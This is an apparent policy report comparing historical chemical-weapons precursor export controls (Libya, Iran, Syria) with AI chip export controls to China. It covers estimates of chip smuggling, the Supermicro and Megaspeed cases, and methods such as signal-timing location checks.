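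In 1987 and 1988 an Iranian diplomat arranged for a West German company to buy 210 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, from the American manufacturer Alcolac. The company sent it in three shipments through Greece and Singapore, which is now also a suspected route for AI chips. The first two shipments, 90 tonnes in all, reached Iran. American customs agents intercepted the third. Alcolac pleaded guilty to selling the chemical when it knew, or had reason to know, that Singapore was not the final destination.

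This was smuggling, and enforcement eventually worked against it. Customs stopped 57% of the total by weight, although the 90 tonnes that got through might have been as much as Iran could use at the time. Tucker reconstructed the case of Peter Walaschek, a German middleman in Iran's purchases, and concluded in 2008 that trafficking methods had not changed fundamentally since that case.

Coordination among suppliers also had some success. Zanders describes a Dutch subsidiary of a British firm that planned to build a pesticide plant in Iran that would have handled a nerve agent precursor. The United States lobbied against the sale within the Australia Group until the Dutch government intervened. Iran then approached Swiss and Italian firms, which withdrew under American pressure. By early 1990 European diplomats believed that construction had stopped. The Dutch government acted on a promise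 of confidentiality, so there may have been other, unpublicized refusals.

In March 1989 India's state-owned State Trading Corporation reportedly sold Iran 60 tonnes of another precursor. The Group's members required export licences for that chemical, but India was not a member. In 1995 the *Washington Times* reported a German intelligence finding that at least three Indian companies were helping Iran to build a secret chemical weapons complex. The companies said it was a pesticide factory.

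Chinese firms became the more important suppliers in the 1990s, selling production equipment as well as chemicals. They sold Iran reactor vessels with corrosion-resistant linings, air filtration equipment and the technology to make such equipment itself. In May 1997 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies, a Hong Kong company and five Chinese individuals for knowingly contributing to Iran's programme. One of the companies, Jiangsu Yongli, had reportedly helped Iran to build a factory for dual-use chemical equipment. The United States sanctioned it again in 2001, reportedly for bringing the factory into operation.

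Sanctions could reach suppliers whose own government would not stop them, but they were weak. Under the law the United States used most often after 2000, a penalty lasted two years and barred the firm from American government contracts and from buying controlled American goods, which hardly mattered to a firm without American business. The same suppliers kept drawing complaints and sanctions for years. An American official complained in 2005 that China had been unable to stop Chen Qingchang, one of the five individuals sanctioned in 1997, and Washington was still sanctioning the equipment maker Zibo in 2011. Chinese customs did stop two tonnes of a precursor bound for Iran in June 2006, reportedly after a tip from the American embassy.

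China's treaty obligations did not close the gap either. China and Iran joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but NTI's *Iran Chemical Overview* notes that in the mid-1990s Iran had imported several tonnes of a precursor that was on the Australia Group's list, though not in the treaty's schedules. A Chinese company reportedly sold Iran 500 tonnes of the same chemical in 1998. The convention still forbids its members to help anyone make chemical weapons, but it is hard to disprove a seller's claim that the buyer makes pesticides.

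What Iran gained from all this is uncertain. Iran Watch's *Iran Chemical Milestones* (2019) records a 1996 CIA estimate that Iran had several thousand tonnes of chemical agent and could make another 1,000 a year. Ten years later the US Director of National Intelligence wrote of a "small, covert" stockpile. Iran says that it ended the programme after the war with Iraq and destroyed the facilities under international inspection. NTI warns that many claims about Iran's arsenal cannot be checked in open sources and that purchases of dual-use goods have been used as evidence for them. American concern has since shifted to incapacitating drugs. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, argues that the programme has probably shifted towards targeted attacks and use inside Iran.

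Iran also became a supplier, as American analysts had feared Iraq would. In 2011 Libyan fighters found 517 artillery shells and eight bombs filled with mustard gas, in cases with Persian markings. The United States concluded that Iran had sent them in the 1980s, reportedly in exchange for naval mines.

### Syria: a gap in time

Syria's suppliers are much less well documented. The clearest admission came from Britain. In July 2014 the foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that British companies had exported hundreds of tonnes of chemicals to Syria between 1983 and 1986. He thought Syria had probably used them to make nerve agents, including sarin. The first of these sales came before Western governments began to license exports of such chemicals in 1984.

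Controls on exports to Syria followed gradually. The United States restricted exports of eight chemicals to Iran, Iraq and Syria in July 1987. Belgium had Syria under a "temporary embargo" by the end of 1986, but Zanders found that the list recording this was secret. Only customs and the licensing service received it, while exporters worked from a simplified list that put Syria in the same broad category as most of the world.

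Syria later found help outside the controlling group. According to American diplomatic reports from 2006, Iranian engineers planned to help Syria build plants that could make tens to hundreds of tonnes of precursors. It is unclear whether the plants were ever finished.

After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of them precursors. Ships had taken the declared stock out of the country by the end of June 2014. International inspectors later concluded that Syria's air force had dropped sarin in March 2017, so either the declaration was incomplete or Syria had resumed production. Some of the old supply chain was still unclear. The German government told parliament in *Deutsche Zulieferungen an die Chemiewaffenprogramme* (2015) that it had a strong interest in finding out whether German companies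 had illegally exported goods for weapons production in Syria or Iraq.

European prosecutors have since brought cases over other shipments. In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies of sending 168 tonnes of a common solvent to Syria and Lebanon between 2014 and 2016 without the required licences. Thirty years earlier, Antwerp shippers had faced charges only over the paperwork for shipments to Rabta.

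### Coalition size and slow law

| | Libya | Iran | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state sought | A complete plant, the know-how to run it, and precursors | Precursors at first, then production equipment and the means to make it | Precursors, later plants to make them |
| Main known suppliers | Imhausen and other West German firms, Barbouti's IBI, Belgian shippers | Western brokers, then Indian, Chinese and Russian firms | British and other Western firms, later Iran |
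| What governments stopped | Little before the exposure in 1989; outside help became harder to get afterwards | 120 of 210 tonnes of thiodiglycol; a European pesticide plant | Little is known of any refusals in the 1980s |
| What the state ended up with | A poorly working plant and about 25 tonnes of mustard gas | Disputed: estimates run from a small stock to several thousand tonnes | About 1,300 declared tonnes, and some capability after that |

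A larger coalition would have done little about Rabta. West Germany, Belgium and Japan were all founding members of the Australia Group, and Libya bought from companies in each of them. The members were also poor at sharing what they knew. At the Group's meeting in April 1988, delegations named Japanese companies as participants in the Libyan project but no German ones. A month later, the United States gave the West German government the name of a German company, Imhausen.

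Coalition size mattered far more for Iran. European governments and companies turned down its request for a pesticide plant, but Indian and Chinese firms were willing to sell what Europe would not. That gap could also close without a supplier joining the Group, as American intelligence last listed India as one of Iran's main suppliers in 1996, more than twenty years before India became a member. China has never joined, and Iran could keep buying from Chinese firms until it learned to make the equipment itself.

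All three states benefited from slow legislation. The European Commission proposed common controls on precursors in 1984, but member states failed to adopt them. Belgium began requiring licenses for the transit of such chemicals in December 1989, almost four years after the ship called at Antwerp. Libya made its first mustard gas about five years after Imhausen's contract, and for nearly all of that time it was legal in West Germany to sell the plans.

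## Leakage: how many AI chips get through

Libya, Iran and Syria bought partly through gaps in the law and partly from smugglers, and Chinese AI companies have used both routes too. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could in most cases lawfully rent controlled chips in a Malaysian data centre. Moving the same chips into China without a licence is smuggling, which is the main form of leakage from the newer controls.

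No government has published a count of the AI chips that have evaded export controls. UN inspectors could work out what Iraq had bought because Iraq lost a war and had to open its files and factories, but no inspectors will check serial numbers in Chinese data centres. Nvidia's sales records do not provide a count either, because Nvidia sells chips to server makers, which build them into machines and sell those on, so a chip may change hands several more times. Investigators and journalists uncover only some of the schemes, so any total has to include a guess about the rest.

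Export enforcers probably miss a good deal of AI chip smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) compares the roughly $140 million that smugglers probably made in just three reported cases with the roughly $55 million a year that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had to enforce all its export controls.

### Counting from both ends

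The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's computing capacity. Epoch thinks there is a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a seller. The researchers therefore estimated the total twice, once from each end.

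The diversion estimate starts with twelve alleged schemes that prosecutors or journalists described in 2024 and 2025, leaving out any known to have failed. Together they come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The smallest involves a college student and six chips, while the two largest make up almost nine-tenths of the H100e total. The case involving the American server maker Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100e, and the one involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, accounts for up to 111,000.

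Some of these allegations may be false or inflated, and some diverted chips may never have reached China, so the model discounts the list. It uses an accuracy rate of about 80% for reports in general and separate ranges for the two big cases. For Supermicro, where there is an indictment, the range is $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers. For Megaspeed, where there was only press reporting, the range is zero to 50,000 chips.

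The model then divides what remains by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch AI put this at about 25%, based partly on estimates that investigators detect a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It expected a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender can expose many earlier shipments. The diversion side of the model gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

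Selling these chips is legal in China, and resellers there advertise for customers. In the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 active distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to stock the chips. The model uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and a wider range for 2025, when fewer reporters had counted them. It assumes that each seller moves between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when Washington had stopped sales of the H20. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that end users arrange the rest themselves.

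If 75 sellers each moved 1,600 chips in a year, they would account for 120,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000. The simulation repeats this calculation many times with randomly drawn values, and a few draws with very large sellers raise the result. For resale, the median is 700,000 H100e, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The final figure is a weighted average of the diversion and resale estimates, with more weight on diversion because that estimate is based on specific cases. The result is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging draws from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, since an extreme draw from one distribution rarely coincides with an equally extreme draw from the other. This narrowing is fully justified only if errors in the two estimates are independent.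 Several of the same cases inform both, so a mistaken newspaper report would push them in the same direction, and the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

### The detection rate

The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on the share that investigators and reporters have found. Suppose that 170,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, which is about what remains after the model's discounts. Three-quarters of the Supermicro total, half of Megaspeed's and all the small cases come to roughly 190,000, and an accuracy of 80% would cut that to about 150,000. The table divides 170,000 by three detection rates to estimate the total. Its last column assumes that China has another 1.2 million H100e of legally imported and Chinese-made chips, which is roughly what Epoch AI's figures imply.

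| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Never detected (H100e) | Smuggled share of the chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,700,000 | 1,530,000 | 59% |
| 25% | 680,000 | 510,000 | 36% |
| 80% | 212,500 | 42,500 | 15% |

Smugglers supply most of China's AI chips at the top of the table and are a minor source at the bottom. The detection rate affects the total more than anything else in the diversion model. The range for the accuracy of reports, 61% to 94%, changes the total by about half. The Megaspeed case changes it by about a factor of two. At a 25% detection rate, the total is 460,000 H100e if Megaspeed smuggled nothing and 900,000 if all 50,000 of the disputed chips went to China.

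Using one rate for every case is also questionable. At 25%, the Supermicro case implies the equivalent of three more schemes of the same size that nobody had found. A scheme that ships billions of dollars' worth of servers involves suppliers, lenders and data centres, and one of them is likely to notice. If investigators and reporters had found every large scheme but only a quarter of the small ones, the total in the worked example would be about 260,000 H100e. But officials may know of large cases long before the public does. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on the suspicious Supermicro shipments well before prosecutors revealed the case.

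### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS had made the first serious estimate of leakage in June 2025, for 2024 alone. Its median was about 140,000 chips, but it thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled small orders through shell companies separately from large orders by cloud companies acting as fronts. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

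ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025, which gave 312,000 H100e. The same simulation had given 240,000 before the Supermicro charges became public, so a single indictment raised the estimate by 30%.

| | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Both years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), as converted by Epoch AI | No estimate | No estimate |
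| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips are closer together than estimates of their total computing power, because much of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers carried. CNAS assumed that a third of the 2024 chips were A100s, which have about a third of an H100's computing power, while ChinaTalk counted every chip as equivalent to one H100. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips were the much faster Blackwells.

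The three estimates fall within one another's ranges, but this is weak confirmation because they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS number, the resale side of Epoch AI's model follows the CNAS method, and all three depend heavily on the same press investigations. They also measure China's total differently. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e includes about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad, so smuggled chips make up only 16% of it. Without the rented chips, the share is 25%, much closer to Epoch AI's third.

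### Malaysia's customs records

Trade statistics offer a check that does not rely on indictments or interviews. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would explain such a gap, because smugglers have much more reason to mislead Malaysian customs than Chinese customs.

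At the prices in the Supermicro case, where $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would represent around 180,000 H100e. If importers declared black-market prices, which can be up to twice as high, it might be only 90,000. Even then, a single transit country would account for a substantial part of the 660,000.

Mismatched trade figures are common, however. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it sends them. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia can therefore be recorded under different countries without anyone having lied. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. The best evidence that many of these servers contain AI chips is their price. In 2026, servers entering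 China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, far above that of an ordinary server.

The same article estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. An H100 draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. This figure extends into 2026, so it does not contradict the lower estimates for the end of 2025, but outsiders cannot check it because it rests partly on private data.

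Seizures are tiny compared with the unexplained trade between Malaysia and China. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips, which the shipper had declared as electrical components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At the average rate for 2024 and 2025, the unexplained trade would exceed the value of that shipment in less than three days. The server maker Gigabyte has since said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

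### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, when BIS tightened its chip thresholds. According to the indictment, the defendants arranged sales to a company in South-East Asia that could not have stored or used so many machines, and brokers sent most of them on to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, relays press reports that the buyer was a firm in Bangkok. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred.

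The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that the intermediary received. Prosecutors gave a specific figure for arrivals in China only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth of servers got there. If those servers had the same mix of chips, they would amount to about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the amount on Epoch AI's list.

One defendant, a contractor named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun whom prosecutors describe as a fixer, pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish the scheme's full size or anyone else's guilt.

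Liaw denies the charges (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial was due in November, but the court put it off until March 2027 because a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, which his lawyer said might matter to the defence (Patel 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). A trial could produce the shipping records that outside researchers lack.

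Courts have so far confirmed only a small part of the alleged total. The 1,776 H100s in the case of the company Hao Global are one of the few quantities on the list that come from a plea deal. The chief executive of Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, has pleaded not guilty in another case. The Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, with alleged shipments worth billions of dollars.

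### Megaspeed

Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023, three weeks after BIS barred sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Four days before the certification, a newly created Singapore company had become its owner. McGuire notes that Megaspeed then had no customers or experience running data centres, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. But it soon had a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. Because it was a Singapore company on paper, suppliers could ship to it without a licence.

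By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Much of its business was renting them to Chinese companies, which was generally legal. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000 or so, according to press reports that Grunewald collects. The smuggling allegation concerns the chips that Nvidia could not find. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

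Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it had found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the total alleged on Epoch AI's list would fall by up to 111,000 H100 equivalents, or almost two-fifths.

Officials have not settled the question. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation and announced no charges in its statement of 17 November 2026. Singapore's police found no offence, but they warned Huang and barred her from re-entering the country, according to The Straits Times'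 *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations in Singapore continue. After Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, the company reportedly kept receiving chips from other companies that Nvidia supplied.

In November, two people who know Alice Huang made a larger allegation, telling reporters that she had helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China. The total may include chips that Megaspeed bought, and no court has tested the claim. If it is even half right, Epoch AI's list was missing at least one very large scheme in April, which weakens the argument that big schemes rarely stay hidden.

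### Jensen Huang's testimony

*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in closed-door questioning by a House committee on 1 December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. He said the company had not known.

Jensen Huang repeated the admission in public before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to server makers. In his written evidence (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He wrote of the Singapore company, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He also said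 that he had not thought Alice Huang was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

These answers are a change from May 2025, when Huang said there was no evidence of diversion to China. They leave Nvidia's legal position intact for now, because it depends mostly on what the company knew at the time of each sale. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. McGuire sees at least a massive compliance failure and thinks the hearings missed their most important aim, because Huang did not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed or on to China.

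Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in its reply to a report about banned chips in a state-owned company's network, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That description is defensible relative to world supply, because 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips is only about 3% of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers have sold, but the same chips would be about a third of China's capacity.

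### Leakage when the buyer needs hundreds of thousands

Chemical export controls fail if leakage lets a weapons programme make enough agent for its military purpose, as may have happened in Iran. But AI developers compete with one another, so the size of a chip leak matters mainly in comparison with rivals' computing power, which keeps growing.

At the end of 2025, 660,000 H100e was roughly equal to the computing power of xAI, the American company behind the Grok models. The low end of the range is less than half of xAI's stock, and the high end is almost two and a half times that stock. A single Chinese laboratory with all the smuggled chips could therefore have matched xAI, which was one of several leading American laboratories.

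The smuggled chips do not seem to be concentrated in a single laboratory. One Chinese seller told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Chips in lots of this size are useful for running finished models or training smaller ones, but not for a large training run. Owners of smuggled clusters also have to do without Nvidia's repair service, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can replace it.

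But rental companies can gather scattered chips. According to Chinese financing filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China owned by a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings.

Controls that leak at the estimated rate can hold back a country's largest developers while doing little to stop a determined buyer who needs far fewer chips. A military institute that wants to run an existing model for its own analysts might need hundreds or a few thousand, and several of the smaller schemes on Epoch AI's list allegedly moved between 1,600 and 10,000 each.

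The largest developers also need new deliveries each year, because a stock of 2024 chips becomes less competitive as rivals install faster ones. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. To keep up that pace, smugglers would have to bring in well over a million in 2026, through countries where the United States tightened licence requirements in November and where Nvidia has begun using software to check where its chips are.

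## Checking where controlled goods are after sale

Nvidia's tracking software responds to an old weakness of export licensing. Officials decide on a sale before it takes place, largely from what the buyer tells them. The end-use certificate contains the buyer's promise about how the goods will be used, but it doesn't show whether the buyer keeps it. To find out, somebody has to inspect the goods after delivery or check records that the buyer does not control.

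UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body for Iraq, concluded that licensing based on certificates, without on-site checks, could not fully solve the problem of dual-use shipments.

### Visits after shipment

The most direct check is a visit, which BIS calls a post-shipment verification. An American official goes to the address on the licence, asks to see the machine and compares it with the export papers. This can expose a front company with an empty office, or a fermenter that has moved to another site. But a visit shows only where the machine was that day, and it needs the host government's consent.

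China withheld that consent for about two years, until 2022. That October BIS announced that it would put a company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy, if the company's government blocked a check for 60 days. After another 60 days BIS could move the company to the Entity List. Chinese officials soon let visits resume, and in December BIS took some two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List. The threat worked on companies that still wanted to buy American goods, but it would mean little to a company that had already lost access to them.

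Inspectors can detect a large shortfall by checking a small random sample of items, though this will not show where the missing items are. Nvidia at first could not find roughly 37% of Megaspeed's chips. If an inspector had drawn ten serial numbers at random from the full list, the chance that all ten chips were present would have been about 0.63¹⁰, or 1%.

### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

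The Chemical Weapons Convention makes checking routine. Each year its members declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities, along with their national imports and exports of those chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit some of the plants and compare the declarations with the records and equipment there. Because the exporting and importing countries both declare the same trade, the organisation can also compare their figures. These often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as different methods of counting, so a mismatch is only a reason to ask questions.

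Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover sites that governments have declared. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands one is making a public accusation, and may have to reveal its intelligence to justify it. Declarations can leave out a great deal. After Syria joined in 2013, staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons kept finding gaps in its declaration, which Syria amended more than a dozen times. Routine inspections are much better at confirming that a declared factory is not making weapons than at finding an undeclared one.

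### Tracking Iraq's imports

The UN tried a tighter system in Iraq. In 1995 the Security Council allowed countries to buy Iraqi oil so that Iraq could pay for humanitarian goods. More trade would bring in more dual-use goods, so in 1996 the UN began to track them. Governments reported exports of these goods to Iraq, Iraq separately reported the imports, and UN inspectors in the country could check what had happened to the goods.

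Before they withdrew in December 1998, the inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use any declared import in a banned programme. They did find several cases in which Iraqi facilities had obtained goods without the required declaration. Iraq said the facilities had bought them from private traders on the "local market". Neither set of notifications mentioned these goods, so without inspectors in Iraq the UN might never have known about them.

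The system ran without inspectors for the next four years. Supplier governments kept sending notifications. Iraq kept preparing its own but did not send them, and handed over a summary only in late 2002. In the meantime it imported at least 380 missile engines through trading companies for a missile that UNMOVIC later ruled illegal. It also bought corrosion-resistant chemical equipment and DNA sequencers without UN approval, though it used these for permitted work. UNMOVIC concluded that confidence requires effective export controls by every potential supplier, notification of both exports and imports, and on-site inspection.

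### Why the paper trail lasted

The inspectors could reconstruct purchases that Iraq had made a decade earlier because an international sale leaves records in several countries. The sale of a single machine may produce a tender, an offer, a contract, an insurance document, a bill of lading, a customs form and a letter of credit. Iraq could destroy its own copies, but the supplier, the shipping company and the foreign bank had theirs. The codes on Iraqi bank accounts also showed which organisation's budget had paid.

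The inspectors' most valuable trail began with the original containers of growth media, the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria. They traced the containers to the supplier, who told them which types Iraq had bought and in what quantities. They used this information to press Iraq, which reluctantly disclosed parts of its biological weapons programme in 1995. Suppliers' records also helped inspectors identify dozens of pieces of undeclared chemical equipment. Since Iraqi officials did not know exactly what the inspectors had learned, they sometimes named suppliers that the inspectors had never heard of.

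The paper trail was incomplete and slow to emerge. Some governments would not reveal how far their companies had helped Iraq, and others shared their most sensitive files only after the UN had shown that it could keep them confidential. Evidence from 1988 was still useful in 1995 because the UN was trying to find out whether Iraq had a hidden weapons programme. But a smuggled AI chip does most of its useful work in its first few years, so records that surface seven years later might help convict the smuggler but would do little to limit the buyer's computing power.

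### Five ways to locate a chip

An AI chip differs from a fermenter in one helpful respect, which is that it normally runs in a computer connected to a network and can answer questions about itself. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a study that he wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared five kinds of check:

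- physical inspection, in which someone visits the chips;
- mail-in inspection, in which the owner sends chips to be examined;
- video inspection;
- inventory management tools, the software with which companies keep track of their equipment;
- geolocation, which can use satellite positioning, the networks to which a chip connects, or the time that signals take to reach it and return.

CSET assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In its judgement, only physical inspection and signal timing currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some are also weak on accuracy or verifiability. Feldgoise and his colleagues recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four.

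*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, accepts that a video tour is easier to fake than a visit but still proposes using one as a cheap follow-up. Signal timing would be the first check, and an odd result would trigger a video call or a visit. CSET also sees physical inspection as a useful supplement to timing, especially for following up leads.

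### What a quick reply proves

Signal timing relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a question, the chip replies with a digital signature, and the server measures the delay. The signal has to go out and come back, so

distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the signal covered at most 1,200 kilometres in total and the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the realistic limit is nearer 400 kilometres. The chip is not in China, because the nearest part of China's Hainan island is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to go there and back. Servers in other cities can narrow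 the area further, because the chip must be within the distance limit for each server.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A chip in China might take 40 milliseconds to reply, but so could a chip in Singapore on a congested network. The method can confirm that a chip is in the right region, while a late reply or none at all is a reason to investigate further. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* rates signal timing as less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake.

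Small delays also make the location less precise. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels 20 miles and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so an unexplained delay of that length is enough to cause an error of that size. Accuracy of 20 miles is ample for telling Malaysia from mainland China, but not for telling two neighbouring data centres apart, and it might not be enough to distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just over the strait in Malaysia.

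### Cost and coverage

CSET then compared the cost-effectiveness of the two methods in more than ten million simulated scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspection did not detect more chips per dollar than signal timing in any scenario. The likely reason is that every visit needs an inspector and a journey, while a server can check another thousand chips for very little money. The result is relative, so it would hold even if both methods missed most of the smuggling. Feldgoise says that the added cost to smugglers could deter some of them but that the size of this effect is "unknowable".

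He also grants that signal timing has serious limitations, including that it cannot show who is using a chip. A server in Singapore takes the same time to reply whether it is running a local bank's software or training a model for a Chinese company. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this its main argument against chip tracking, saying that a location means something only in context. This is a weak objection to using location checks against smuggling, since a chip in Shanghai without a licence violates the controls whoever uses it. It is a stronger objection to relying on the checks to police rented computing.

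Timing checks also reveal little while chips are in transit or storage, as IAPS points out, because a crated chip cannot respond. They would not have settled the argument over Megaspeed's warehouses. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had instead secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers were likely to divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This works only for a few shipments that investigators already suspect.

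### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced in May 2025, would make checks on exported chips a legal duty. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would require exporters of advanced AI chips, and of computers containing them, to provide a "chip security mechanism" before shipment. They would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or misuse.

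The bill was ready for a vote of the full House of Representatives by 26 March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. An amendment dated 28 June was more cautious and would require the Commerce Department to assess which mechanisms could reliably detect diversion, what they would cost and whether they were technically feasible (House Rules Committee, 2026). Like the AI Overwatch Act, the bill is now due to pass as part of the annual defence bill, but it had not become law by 5 December.

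The Act's effect will depend on which mechanisms the Commerce Department accepts. The draft described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) would allow facility inspections, signal timing or attestations by companies. An attestation is a promise much like the end-use certificate, though a company would make it after delivery. Faisal describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring, and CSET found inventory tools not secure enough. If exporters can choose the cheapest option, the law might add paperwork but few real checks.

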